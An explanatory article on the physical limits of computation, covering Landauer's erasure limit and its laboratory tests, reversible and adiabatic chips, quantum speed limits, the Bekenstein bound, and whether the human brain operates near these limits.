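# Physical limits of computation and whether brains sit near them

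## What the claim says and how computing is measured

The physical limits of computation are the bounds that the laws of physics place on any device that processes information, including chips and brains. Such a device takes up space and gives off heat, and its parts need time to signal to one another. Physics sets minimums for some of these quantities, and engineers use them to judge how much better computers could become. People now also cite these limits when they argue about how intelligent machines could be. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of two LED bulbs, and some writers hold that the brain is already close to the best that physics allows, so machines cannot become much more intelligent than people. Others put the limits many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the brain.

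Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, makes the claim bluntly in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do whatever people can do.) He calls human intelligence "a physical boundary that we cannot cross" for lack of energy, and says digital computing is close to the same limits. Other versions are weaker. The physicist Lawrence Krauss argued in 2015 that a computer with the storage and processing power of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of what all of humanity uses, while the brain uses 10 watts. Closing that gap of twelve orders of magnitude would take about 40 doublings of efficiency, or 120 years at Krauss's rate of three years per doubling. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, replied that efficiency had been doubling every 1.57 years, which would shorten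 the 120 years to 63, and that few AI developers expect to stay with current designs.

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, give a far larger figure. They estimate that a machine three times as capable as a single human brain would draw 9.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. But they confine the argument to present semiconductor technology and write that they do not think superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) impossible in principle. Dettmers is therefore the only one describing a hard limit, since Krauss, Stiefel and Coggan are describing the machines of their day.

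Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that human brains are nowhere near the limits of physical possibility. They hold that physics allows minds that copy themselves and think tens of thousands of times faster than people, perhaps millions. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) instead estimate possible gains in energy efficiency in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, which they call a rough research note. They think chips could do about 200 times more computation per unit of energy with the present kind of technology, and about three million times more at the Landauer limit, the least heat a machine must release when it erases one bit of information.

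Forecasts of AI far more capable than people sound strange, which is weak evidence against them. A conflict with established physics would be much stronger evidence. Thermodynamics has survived several revolutions in physics, and *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) points out that people who know some physics treat a thermodynamic argument almost as a mathematical proof. If Dettmers's boundary had that standing, nobody would need to examine the forecasts one by one to reject them.

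The brain's distance from the limit also affects how fast progress could be once machines match people. Jacob Cannell, who thinks the brain is close to the practical limits, reasons in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that if hardware could still improve a millionfold past the brain's level, chips might have two decades of progress left after machines matched people, and AI might compress those decades into much less time. If the brain is near the limit, hardware that matched it would have little room left to improve.

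### Three kinds of limit

Writers on both sides use "limit" for three different things, and a good part of the quarrel comes from sliding between them.

A fundamental limit follows from the laws of physics, whatever the machine is made of. For example, no signal travels faster than light, in copper or in nerve. The Landauer limit is also fundamental, and *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats limits on that scale as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware". The Landauer limit applies only to steps that discard information, as present chips do all the time. Reversible computers, whose steps could run backwards, would in principle avoid it, but whether anyone could make them practical is an open question.

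A practical limit applies to one kind of technology, here mainly irreversible electronics at room temperature, meaning circuits that discard information as they go. In Davidson and colleagues' figures, the ceiling for present chip technology and the Landauer limit differ by a factor of about 15,000, so someone who says that chips are "near the limit" may be right about the first and wrong by four orders of magnitude about the second. In the discussion under the 2023 reply to his essays, Cannell accepted that he should take care to write "limits for conventional computation", a qualifier he had sometimes dropped. A practical limit also depends on a guess about what people will invent. If the case against more efficient wiring is that light is too bulky and superconductors too impractical, it holds only until someone gets one of them to work or finds an alternative.

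Other limits come from what evolution could build from cells within a body. Sandberg notes that a brain has to consist of cells with a particular kind of metabolism, and that organisms have to build themselves from the inside and deal with the problems of one particular environment. Evolution also cannot start afresh. In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, the neurobiologist Heinrich Reichert likens this to building a battleship out of modified aeroplane parts. Physics contributes to these limits, because heat jostles the tiny channels that nerve cells use to make their signals, which causes more noise in thinner nerve fibres. But an engineer need not use such channels. Simon Laughlin, a Cambridge neuroscientist who worked out how thin such fibres can get, doubts that even brains face a hard limit comparable to the speed of light, and expects diminishing returns instead.

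Dettmers's boundary for human intelligence is of this biological sort. His reason is that a pregnant woman has to feed two brains, and that her gut could not take in enough nutrients if both were bigger. Whether or not that is right about mothers, a data centre has a power line. (His case about chips has other grounds, chiefly the cost of moving data.)

### Bits, FLOPs, joules and watts

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Computers usually store each character of plain English text as eight bits, so a page of 2,000 characters takes 16,000 bits.

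An operation is any step that an analyst chooses to treat as basic, such as flipping a switch or adding two numbers, so a count of operations means little unless one knows which operations were counted. Most of the literature on AI uses the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation, with a limited number of digits. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Frontier, the fastest supercomputer when Stiefel and Coggan wrote, reached 1.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s.

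A single FLOP can erase several bits. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and rounding the answer to 8 bits turns 16 bits of input into 8 bits of output, so a machine that keeps only the answer loses 8 bits. Davidson and colleagues add a little for intermediate steps and assume that each FLOP erases 10 bits. The number is larger at higher precision.

A joule is about the energy it takes to lift an apple by one metre. A watt is one joule per second, so watts measure how fast something uses energy. An electric kettle draws about 2,000 watts. A brain running at 20 watts uses 1.7 million joules a day, which is about 410 food calories, or the energy in about four bananas.

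The large numbers in this field are easier to grasp as lengths of time. One hundred seconds is two orders of magnitude longer than one second. Eleven and a half days is six orders of magnitude longer, and nearly 32,000 years is twelve, the size of the gap Krauss described.

A machine's energy per operation is its power in watts divided by its operations per second. Frontier drew 21 million watts, which works out to about 12 trillionths of a joule per FLOP. A second Frontier would have doubled both the operations per second and the power drawn, leaving the energy per operation unchanged. A limit on energy per operation therefore does not by itself cap how much computing anyone can do, because more power allows more operations.

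Comparing power alone can mislead when machines run at different speeds. Stiefel and Coggan start from a detailed simulation of ten million mouse neurons that drew 270 kilowatts. The computer took more than eight hours to simulate one second of brain activity, so that second used nearly eight billion joules. Comparing only the watts would understate the energy the simulation needed by a factor of almost 30,000.

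Delay is different from throughput. A lorry full of hard disks moves an enormous number of bits per second on average, but none of them arrive until the next day. Similarly, a thousand chips can share out a thousand independent sums, but they cannot speed up a chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before. The speed of that chain depends on how long each step takes, and here brains and chips differ enormously. Yudkowsky and Soares put the fastest neurons at about a hundred signals a second, and Cannell at about a thousand, while a transistor can switch billions of times a second.

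Memory can be the bottleneck even when operations are plentiful. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, calls computational power "multidimensional" for this reason, and mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all its connections. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step. Cannell estimates that a single graphics chip of 2021 could perform the operations of a brain-sized network at the brain's own slow pace, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold one. The thousand chips needed for memory would have enough processing power to run a thousand copies.

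### The brain in numbers

A neuron is a cell that specialises in signalling. Branching fibres called dendrites bring in signals from other neurons, and a single longer fibre called the axon carries signals out. The cell maintains a voltage across its membrane by pumping ions through it. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions rush in, and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, runs down the axon. At its far end, the axon divides into branches that meet other neurons at junctions called synapses. A spike arriving at a synapse can trigger the release of molecules that cross a thin gap and open channels in the next cell. This slightly raises or lowers the next cell's voltage, making it more or less likely to spike.

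The size of the nudge depends on the synapse's strength, which changes with the history of activity on both sides. A synapse therefore both stores information and computes, while a conventional computer does these jobs in separate parts connected by wiring. Most attempts to count the brain's operations use the synaptic event as their unit, meaning the arrival of one spike at one synapse.

The usual estimate for the number of neurons in the human brain is 86 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to four brains, all from men between 50 and 71, and calculated that with so small a sample the average could be anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. A later study used the same technique on the brains of five women in their seventies and eighties and found an average of 67 billion. Nobody has a good explanation for the difference. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain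 has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the usual estimate. The disagreement doesn't matter for comparisons in orders of magnitude, because even the lowest and highest figures in Goriely's range, 61 and 99 billion, differ by less than a factor of two.

The number of synapses is harder to estimate. Scientific American's *The brain, solved* gives a figure of about 100 trillion (10<sup>14</sup>). Most of the estimates Carlsmith collects fall between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup>, or about 1,000 to 12,000 synapses per neuron.

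The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, or 2 per cent of the body's weight, and takes 20 per cent of the energy a person uses at rest. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* puts its power consumption at 15 to 25 watts. The common round figure is 20 watts, though Stiefel and Coggan use 12 and Krauss used 10.

These numbers can't be converted directly into FLOP/s, because the brain does not do floating-point arithmetic. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking how many bricks a steel bridge is equivalent to. He thinks it is better to ask how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge that does the same job. With many caveats, he estimates that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match what the brain can do, given the right software, and that there is less than a one-in-ten chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed. Estimates for copying the brain's workings, rather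 than matching its abilities, vary far more. In 2008, Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave figures ranging from 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for a coarse model of groups of neurons to 10<sup>43</sup> for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules.

Krauss's figure of 10 terawatts depends almost entirely on a choice of this kind. He did not say how many operations he thought a brain performs, so Sandberg worked backwards from the power. The world's computers at the time used about 25 billionths of a joule for an average operation. At that rate, 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, which is more than most estimates for the brain. Sandberg remarks that multiplying a chosen number of operations by a chosen energy per operation "will give you any answer you want". Carlsmith's estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, at the same energy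 per operation, gives 25 megawatts, slightly more than Frontier drew.

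## The energy cost of erasing a bit

Krauss and Sandberg both based their figures for the energy of an operation on the computers of their day. For a machine that discards information, that energy cannot fall below the Landauer limit, which the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961. The limit can be derived from a thought experiment with a single particle in a box.

The box stands in surroundings at temperature T, and a removable wall divides it into two equal halves. A particle in the left half means 0 and a particle in the right half means 1, so the box is a one-bit memory. Erasing the bit means getting the particle into the left half by a procedure that is the same wherever the particle started. (A procedure that began by checking which side the particle was on would have to store the answer, and that would leave another bit to erase.)

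If a system could equally well be in any of W states, its entropy is k ln W, where ln is the natural logarithm and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>-23</sup> joules per kelvin. Before the erasure the particle has two possible states, so the entropy is k ln 2. Afterwards it has one, and since ln 1 is zero, the entropy is zero. By the second law of thermodynamics total entropy does not fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least the k ln 2 that the box has lost. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q. So Q/T is at least k ln 2, which gives

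Q ≥ kT ln 2.

The same result follows from calculating the work needed to compress the particle's space with a piston. Suppose the wall is removed, so that the particle can move through the whole volume V, and a piston slowly moves in from the right until only the left half remains. The particle keeps hitting the piston, exerting an average pressure of kT divided by the current volume. Compressing the space from V to V/2 therefore takes kT ln 2 of work. Because the surroundings keep the particle at temperature T, its average energy doesn't change, and all the work leaves as heat.

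In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel calls the limit little more than a restatement of the definition of temperature. By that definition, temperature is the energy needed to move a unit of entropy into the surroundings.

At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, the limit is 2.87 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules per bit. At body temperature, 310 K, it is 2.97 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules, so a brain using 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second.

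Cooling a memory lowers the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, but the cooling itself takes energy. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reported on a superconducting memory bit that uses an estimated five times the limit to flip at -269 °C (about 4 K), where the limit is some 72 times lower than at 300 K. However, even a perfect refrigerator releases 72 times as much heat at room temperature as it removes at 4 K, so the limit on total energy is the same as without cooling. Real refrigerators use more energy than this, and Amir notes that cooling considerably shrinks the bit's claimed millionfold advantage over present chips.

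### How many bits a calculation erases

Addition loses information, because different pairs of numbers can have the same sum. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) gives the example of 4, which might have come from 2 + 2 or from 1 + 3. Suppose that each number is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so the pair takes four bits. If a machine keeps only the answer 4, the pair could have been 1 + 3, 2 + 2 or 3 + 1, so log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.6 bits, have been lost. An answer of 0 or 6 loses nothing, since only one pair produces it. The average loss over all 16 pairs is 1.34 bits, which releases at least 3.9 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules of heat at 300 K.

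Real adders lose more information than this because they consist of many small logic gates that each discard some. An AND gate, for example, takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1, so an output of 0 leaves three possible inputs. Davidson and colleagues assume ten erasures per FLOP, which makes the minimum energy for a FLOP about 3 × 10<sup>-20</sup> joules.

A machine can clear a bit without erasing it in this sense. If it holds two copies of the same bit, it can clear the second by flipping it when the first is 1 and leaving it alone when the first is 0. The second copy is now 0 either way, but no information is lost, because repeating the step restores the copy. Reversible computing depends on clearing bits this way. The limit applies only when the bit's old value can't be determined from the rest of the machine, or when it can be but the circuit doesn't use that information.

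### Laboratory tests

Nobody tested the limit for fifty years, largely because 10<sup>-21</sup> joules is too little heat to measure directly. Then physicists learned to calculate the heat from the path of a single particle and the forces on it.

Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, describe in full the first test, which their group in Lyon published in 2012. Their memory was a glass bead in water, two thousandths of a millimetre wide. A laser beam, which attracts such a bead, jumped 10,000 times a second between two points a thousandth of a millimetre apart, creating two traps with an energy barrier between them. At high laser power, the bead would have taken about 3,000 seconds to hop across the barrier by chance. To erase the bit, the experimenters lowered the power until a hop took about 10 seconds, moved the water-filled cell so that the water dragged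 the bead towards the chosen trap, and raised the barrier again. They repeated this a few hundred times for each setting, with the bead starting equally often in each trap.

Slower erasures gave off less heat. Extrapolated to infinitely slow erasure, the average heat was 0.72 kT, compared with a predicted limit of kT ln 2, or 0.693 kT. The limit applies only to the average. Some single runs gave off less heat than that, and a few absorbed heat, because random kicks from the water happened to push the bead the right way.

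In the test's main runs, the bead failed to reach the chosen trap up to 5 per cent of the time, and the average excluded those failures. This affects the comparison with the limit, which is lower when erasure is unreliable and falls to 0.19 kT at 80 per cent success. The group also did not measure the heat from lowering and raising the barrier, which in simulations was about a tenth of the limit for reliable erasure.

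In *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014) used traps that existed only in software. A camera photographed a fluorescent particle every 10 milliseconds, and a computer applied voltages that pushed it just as two real traps would have. This allowed a barrier high enough for complete erasure, which took an average of 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work. In a control, they lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but did not tilt the particle towards either side, so it began and ended with two possible states. That took 0.05 kT. The control is the best evidence for Landauer's explanation, because nearly identical handling of the particle took almost no work when it did not reduce two states to one.

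*Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath* (Dago and Bellon, 2026) lists experiments by other groups that have since confirmed the limit in nanomagnets, electrical circuits and trapped ions. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment that moved charge through a resistor without destroying any information and lost much less energy than kT ln 2. An operation that erases nothing can therefore go below the limit.

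The newest quantum work is less direct because it erased no bits. In *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime*, Aimet, Tajik and colleagues (2024) tested a more general relation between entropy and energy. They held two clouds of very cold rubidium atoms side by side, suddenly cut the link between them and followed them for up to 65 milliseconds. They treated one stretch of the clouds as the system and the rest as its surroundings, then tracked the entropy of the system and the energy of the surroundings. The results matched quantum field theory, and the energy passed to the surroundings played only a small part in the relation.

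### Objections to the principle

Dago and Bellon erased a bit using 78 per cent of the energy given by the Landauer limit. Their memory was a tiny flexible beam whose tip could be on the left or the right, and an electronic circuit created a trap on each side. They set the circuit to switch traps slightly late, after the tip had passed the midpoint. Each late switch took a little energy out of the beam, which cooled it below room temperature.

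Dago and Bellon do not think this refutes Landauer's principle. To switch late, the circuit has to store which side the tip came from, and their measurement leaves out the energy needed to clear that record. With a long enough delay, the measured work would be zero, and the work needed to clear the record would be exactly kT ln 2.

The circuit is called a Maxwell demon, after a thought experiment from 1867. James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that opens and shuts a door between two chambers of gas, letting fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other. One chamber would grow hot and the other cold without any work, violating the second law of thermodynamics. Leo Szilard and Léon Brillouin later argued that the demon's measurements must dissipate energy. In 1982 Charles Bennett, also of IBM, showed that measurement can in principle dissipate none, but that the demon must dissipate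 energy when it clears its memory for the next round.

Most physicists accept this account, but Jun and colleagues list several who do not, among them the philosopher of physics John Norton. One of Norton's objections is that the argument is circular because it assumes the second law, and so can't be used to defend that law against the demon. He has a point about the demon, but his objection doesn't help anyone build a computer that beats the limit. A particle known to be in the left half of the box can push a piston outwards and do kT ln 2 of work, using heat from the surroundings. If resetting the particle took less work than that, repeating the cycle would keep turning the heat of a room into work, in violation of the second law.

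Norton also denies that a stored bit has any entropy to lose, because a memory that holds a 1 does so whether or not anyone knows it. But an erasing procedure has to work for both values without relying on which one is stored. In the Lyon experiment, the physicists knew where the bead was at the start of every run, but the procedure didn't use that information, and the average heat still approached the limit.

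Other critics think the limit is too low to be useful. The physicists Laszlo Kish and Claes-Göran Granqvist argue that controlling such a device takes far more energy than kT ln 2. The experiments cannot rule this out, because they measure only the energy exchanged with the particle. The Lyon laser delivered 15 milliwatts at its lower setting, so a 40-second erasure used 0.6 joules of light, about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> times the limit. If these critics are right, the least energy achievable in practice is above Landauer's limit, though the limit is still a valid lower bound.

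David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute has a milder reservation. He says in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020) that Landauer's reasoning was informal and covers only the special case of two equally likely states and surroundings at a single temperature. The modern version replaces k ln 2 with the actual drop in entropy.

### Why erasing quickly costs more

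A memory reaches the limit only if the erasure is infinitely slow, an assumption that *Optimal finite-time bit erasure under full control* (2020) says "is never valid for practical systems". Faster erasure produces extra heat. If the bead is dragged a distance d through the water in a time t, its speed is d/t, and the drag is proportional to that speed. The extra heat is the drag force times the distance, so it is proportional to d²/t and doubles when the time is halved.

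Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, give the general rule for memories of this kind, in which friction dominates:

W = kT (ln 2 + B/t).

B is roughly the time random thermal motion would take to move the memory from one state to the other, which was about 8 seconds in the Lyon experiment. A ten-second erasure there took about 1.5 kT of energy, or about twice the limit. By the same formula, a one-second erasure would take nearly 9 kT.

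B depends on the device. Barros and colleagues used a vibrating beam like Dago and Bellon's, and its B was about 4 milliseconds, some 2,000 times shorter than the bead's. The extra energy needed to erase a bit quickly is therefore a practical limit, and smaller, faster memories reduce it.

When they erased faster still, in less than the two milliseconds or so that the beam takes to settle, the rule no longer held because heat had no time to escape. Halving the memory's space then doubles its temperature, and even without friction the work is kT rather than kT ln 2, or 44 per cent more. They used a neural network to search for better ways of moving the traps. For erasures lasting about a millisecond, the methods it found cut the work to a quarter, with failure rates of 1 per cent or less. In this range the work rose more slowly with speed than the simple rule predicts.

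None of these devices had to hold billions of bits for years without a mistake. One of the main disputes about the brain is whether a bit that reliable needs about one electronvolt, more than fifty times the limit.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer considered a computer that never deletes anything, but gave the idea up because it would have to record every step and the records would soon fill its memory. In 1973 Bennett showed that the computer could avoid this by running the calculation forwards, copying the answer, and then running the calculation backwards. *Computers of the future*, an article from Works in Progress, compares this to a hiker who retraces their steps and removes every sign of having passed.

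Each step of a reversible computation must have an inverse. An adder can turn 3 and 5 into 3 and 8, because subtracting 3 from 8 recovers the 5. The Toffoli gate can compute AND reversibly. It acts on three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again returns it to 0.

A long calculation made of such gates fills many scratch bits with intermediate results. The machine copies the answer into blank bits, which erases nothing because those bits were already known to be 0. It then applies all the gates again in the opposite order, which returns every scratch bit to 0 without a reset and leaves only the input and the answer.

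The backward run doubles the time. In Bennett's first scheme, the scratch memory also grows with the length of the calculation, so a billion steps might need a billion extra bits. In 1989 he reduced this by splitting the calculation into stages and clearing the scratch bits of one stage before starting the next, though this requires repeating some stages. According to Riedel, the resulting slowdown is a factor of two or three at worst.

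Wolpert does not think any of this gets round the limit, because reusing the machine requires erasing the old input and everything stored along the way, which "wipes out any energy savings". He is right about the old input, since replacing an input or answer takes kT ln 2 of energy per bit, but he overlooks the backward run, which clears the intermediate results without erasing them. In notes that Open Philanthropy published, Riedel replies that most interesting calculations need far more intermediate memory than input and output. A calculation with a thousand bits of input and output and a billion steps would need roughly a thousand erasures rather than a billion.

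Wolpert also warns against confusing two meanings of "reversible". A step is logically reversible if its input can be worked out from its output, and thermodynamically reversible if it causes no overall rise in entropy. Slowly erasing a truly random bit is reversible only in the thermodynamic sense. The box loses k ln 2 of entropy and the surroundings gain the same amount. But the input determines the intermediate results of a calculation, so they are not random. Resetting such a bit as if it were random adds k ln 2 of entropy to the surroundings without lowering the entropy of the machine as a whole. Bennett's backward run avoids this wasted heat.

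### Reversible hardware

Riedel argues, on more practical grounds, that making the logic of present chips reversible would save almost no energy. These chips lose thousands of kT per operation, and erasure accounts for only a few kT of that.

That is true of logic alone, but reversible logic also makes it possible to recover the larger losses. A chip stores a bit as charge on a small capacitance C. Connecting it suddenly to a supply at voltage V wastes ½CV² as heat in the wiring, and draining it later wastes another ½CV². If the supply voltage instead rises gradually over a time t, the loss on charging falls to about CV² × RC/t, where R is the resistance of the path. The charge can flow back to the supply just as gently. This is called adiabatic logic. It needs a path for the returning charge, and as *RENESIS* (2026) explains, no such path exists unless the circuit uncomputes the bit. Otherwise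 the chip has to dump the charge and loses the full CV². (*RENESIS* is a design tool that converts ordinary circuits into reversible ones and weighs the energy they recover against the extra wires and steps they need.)

Reducing the heat requires slower operation. Scientific American's *‘Momentum Computing’ Pushes Technology’s Thermodynamic Limits* notes that avoiding heat altogether would usually mean computing infinitely slowly. A moderate slowdown still saves energy. Running an adiabatic chip at half speed halves both the energy lost per operation and the number of operations per second, so the power falls to a quarter. Two such chips then do the work of one fast chip at half the power. Hannah Earley, then at Cambridge, worked out the relation between heat and speed rigorously in 2022. Quanta Magazine points to AI as the natural use, since AI calculations divide well among many processors.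 The method does not help with a long chain of steps that has to finish quickly, and the extra chips cost money.

Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built reversible prototypes in the 1990s, but these did not save energy in practice. The clearest advance since then is Ice River, a test chip from Earley's London company, Vaire Computing. In August 2025 it used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Michael Frank, a Vaire scientist who worked on the MIT prototypes, says it is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-board power supply that swings back and forth like a pendulum. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.41 for an adder, equivalent to a 29 per cent saving, and 1.77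 for a plain array of capacitors, with data moving at 500 megahertz. Earley told eeNews Europe (*Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy*) that the team had kept the logic simple and unoptimised and put most of its effort into the power supply.

Designs from 2026 could save more energy. In simulations of a 16-nanometre manufacturing process, *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) found that adiabatic circuits used as little as about a fifth of the energy of standard ones, at reduced frequencies. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) describes a design that would recycle about 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next. FirstPrinciples, a physics website, cites theoretical estimates that energy use could fall by a factor of up to 4,000, and says that Vaire plans a commercially competitive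 chip by 2027 or 2028.

Even with a 30 per cent saving, a chip still uses thousands of times more energy per operation than kT ln 2. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire is "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, expects the technology to take a long time to become mainstream because the chips are slow, and packing in more of them to compensate raises the cost.

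## Quantum and gravitational limits on speed and memory

A perfectly reversible computer could in principle run without giving off heat, but its speed and memory would still be finite. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly anything can change, and physicists have used black holes to work out the maximum information an object can hold.

### The fastest possible change

To flip a bit, a machine has to move from one physical state to another that a measurement can reliably tell apart from the first. As Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved in 1998, a system with average energy E needs at least this long to do so:

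t = h/4E.

Here h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10<sup>-34</sup> joule-seconds, and E counts only energy above the lowest level the system can have.

The proof is short. In quantum mechanics, any state is a combination of states with definite energies E<sub>n</sub>, each with a probability p<sub>n</sub>, and each part oscillates at a frequency of E<sub>n</sub>/h. The overlap between the starting state and the state at time t is

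S = Σ p<sub>n</sub> [cos(2πE<sub>n</sub>t/h) − i sin(2πE<sub>n</sub>t/h)].

The two states are fully distinguishable when S is zero, so the cosines and the sines must each add up to zero. For positive x, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this bound to every term and setting both sums to zero gives 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t is at least h/4E.

One electronvolt, or 1.6 × 10<sup>-19</sup> joules, is about the energy of a weak chemical bond. A system with that much energy needs at least 1.03 × 10<sup>-15</sup> seconds for each change, so it can change about 10<sup>15</sup> times a second. It reaches this rate only by switching back and forth between two states. A system that passes through a long series of different states can change half as often.

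An older form of the limit used the spread of a system's energy instead of its average. This left open whether a system with low average energy but a very wide spread could change arbitrarily fast. Margolus and Levitin ruled this out.

A joule allows about 6 × 10<sup>33</sup> changes a second. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for alien technology, still uses this figure. The machine has to hold the energy but need not turn it into heat. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Seth Lloyd gives the example of a magnetic field that flips an atomic nucleus. The energy of their interaction sets the speed of the flip, and none of that energy has to become heat.

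Dividing a fixed amount of energy among many processors does not raise the total number of operations per second. If a thousand logic gates share the energy that one gate had, each runs a thousand times more slowly.

Few systems can reach the limit exactly. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies all those that can, and shows that a system cannot reach it if it has some chance of being in each of its possible states. Thermal noise tends to create this condition.

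### Bremermann's limit

The mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann (1962), in *Self-Organizing Systems-1962*, had proposed a similar limit 36 years earlier. He assumed that a machine represents its data by energy levels and has at most mc² of energy for this, where m is its mass and c the speed of light. He took Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to mean that reading a level in a time t requires a gap of at least h/t between levels. The most efficient arrangement divides the energy into packets of that size and stores one bit in each. The machine can then read at most mc²t/h bits in the time t, or mc²/h bits a second, which is 1.36 × 10<sup>50</sup> for one kilogram.

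Bremermann called this limit a conjecture and meant it to cover living things as well as machines. He used it to argue that speed alone would not solve problems with vast numbers of possibilities. Chess has about 10<sup>120</sup> possible sequences of moves. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at his limit, would process about 10<sup>75</sup> bits a second. It would need at least 10<sup>45</sup> seconds to go through all the sequences, while the universe is about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> seconds old.

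Bremermann's figure is close to the Margolus-Levitin limit, at a quarter of what the theorem gives for the same energy, but the argument behind it is weaker. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that the uncertainty principle limits how fast a state with a given spread of energy can change, and does not set a minimum time for measuring an energy. Bremermann also counted bits sent along channels inside the machine, whereas the theorem counts changes of state.

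### How much an object can store

A system with N distinguishable states can store log<sub>2</sub> N bits. The best-known general limit on the number of bits came from a puzzle about black holes. In *The Limits of Information*, Bekenstein recalls that his supervisor, John Wheeler, posed the puzzle to him in 1971. Mixing hot tea with cold water creates entropy. If someone then tips the mixture into a black hole, the entropy disappears from view, and the second law of thermodynamics seems to fail.

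Bekenstein answered that the black hole has entropy of its own, proportional to the area of its horizon, the surface from which nothing can return. Swallowing the tea enlarges the horizon, which adds more entropy than was lost with the tea. Stephen Hawking set out to discredit the idea, but in 1974 he found that black holes radiate as hot objects do, and his result fixed the ratio of entropy to area.

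This limits ordinary objects too. If the second law is to hold, an object cannot contain more entropy than a black hole gains by swallowing it. A hole of radius r that swallows energy E gains entropy of 4πkrE/ħc, where ħ is h/2π. A hole needs a radius of roughly R to swallow an object of radius R, so the object's entropy cannot be much more than 4πkRE/ħc. A more careful argument halves this, and dividing by k ln 2 converts entropy into bits:

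I ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2).

This is the Bekenstein bound. Horacio Casini proved a version of it from quantum field theory in 2008.

A sphere with a mass of 1.5 kilograms and a radius of 6.7 centimetres is about the size of a brain. Its total mass-energy is 1.35 × 10<sup>17</sup> joules, so the Bekenstein bound limits it to about 2.6 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits. *Genesis*, a paper on the origin of the universe, gives 2.6 × 10<sup>45</sup> bits for a whole person and notes that the bound is probably at least 100 times too high. *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) estimates that the brain's synapses store about 2.8 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, which is 27 orders of magnitude below the bound for the brain-sized sphere.

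Real materials offer a more useful comparison. The brain's 2.8 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits come to about 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits per gram. According to *Interstellar communication. VII. Benchmarking inscribed matter probes* (2017), the magnetic film in a hard disk holds about 10<sup>18</sup> bits per gram, and DNA can hold 5 × 10<sup>20</sup>, about 250 million times the brain's density. Even biological material can therefore store information far more densely than synapses do. The comparison is unfair to the brain, though, because its weight includes everything it needs to read and use its memories, while the figure for DNA covers only the molecule.

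### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

In 2000, Lloyd combined the limits on speed and memory by asking what a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could do. He called it the "ultimate laptop". Its mass is equivalent to 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules, which by the Margolus-Levitin theorem allows 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second.

Lloyd estimated the memory by supposing that all the matter had turned into radiation, which has far more possible states than a solid. A litre of radiation with that energy would have a temperature of 590 million degrees and could store 2.1 × 10<sup>31</sup> bits. This is about eleven orders of magnitude below the Bekenstein bound for an object of that size, since only black holes reach the bound.

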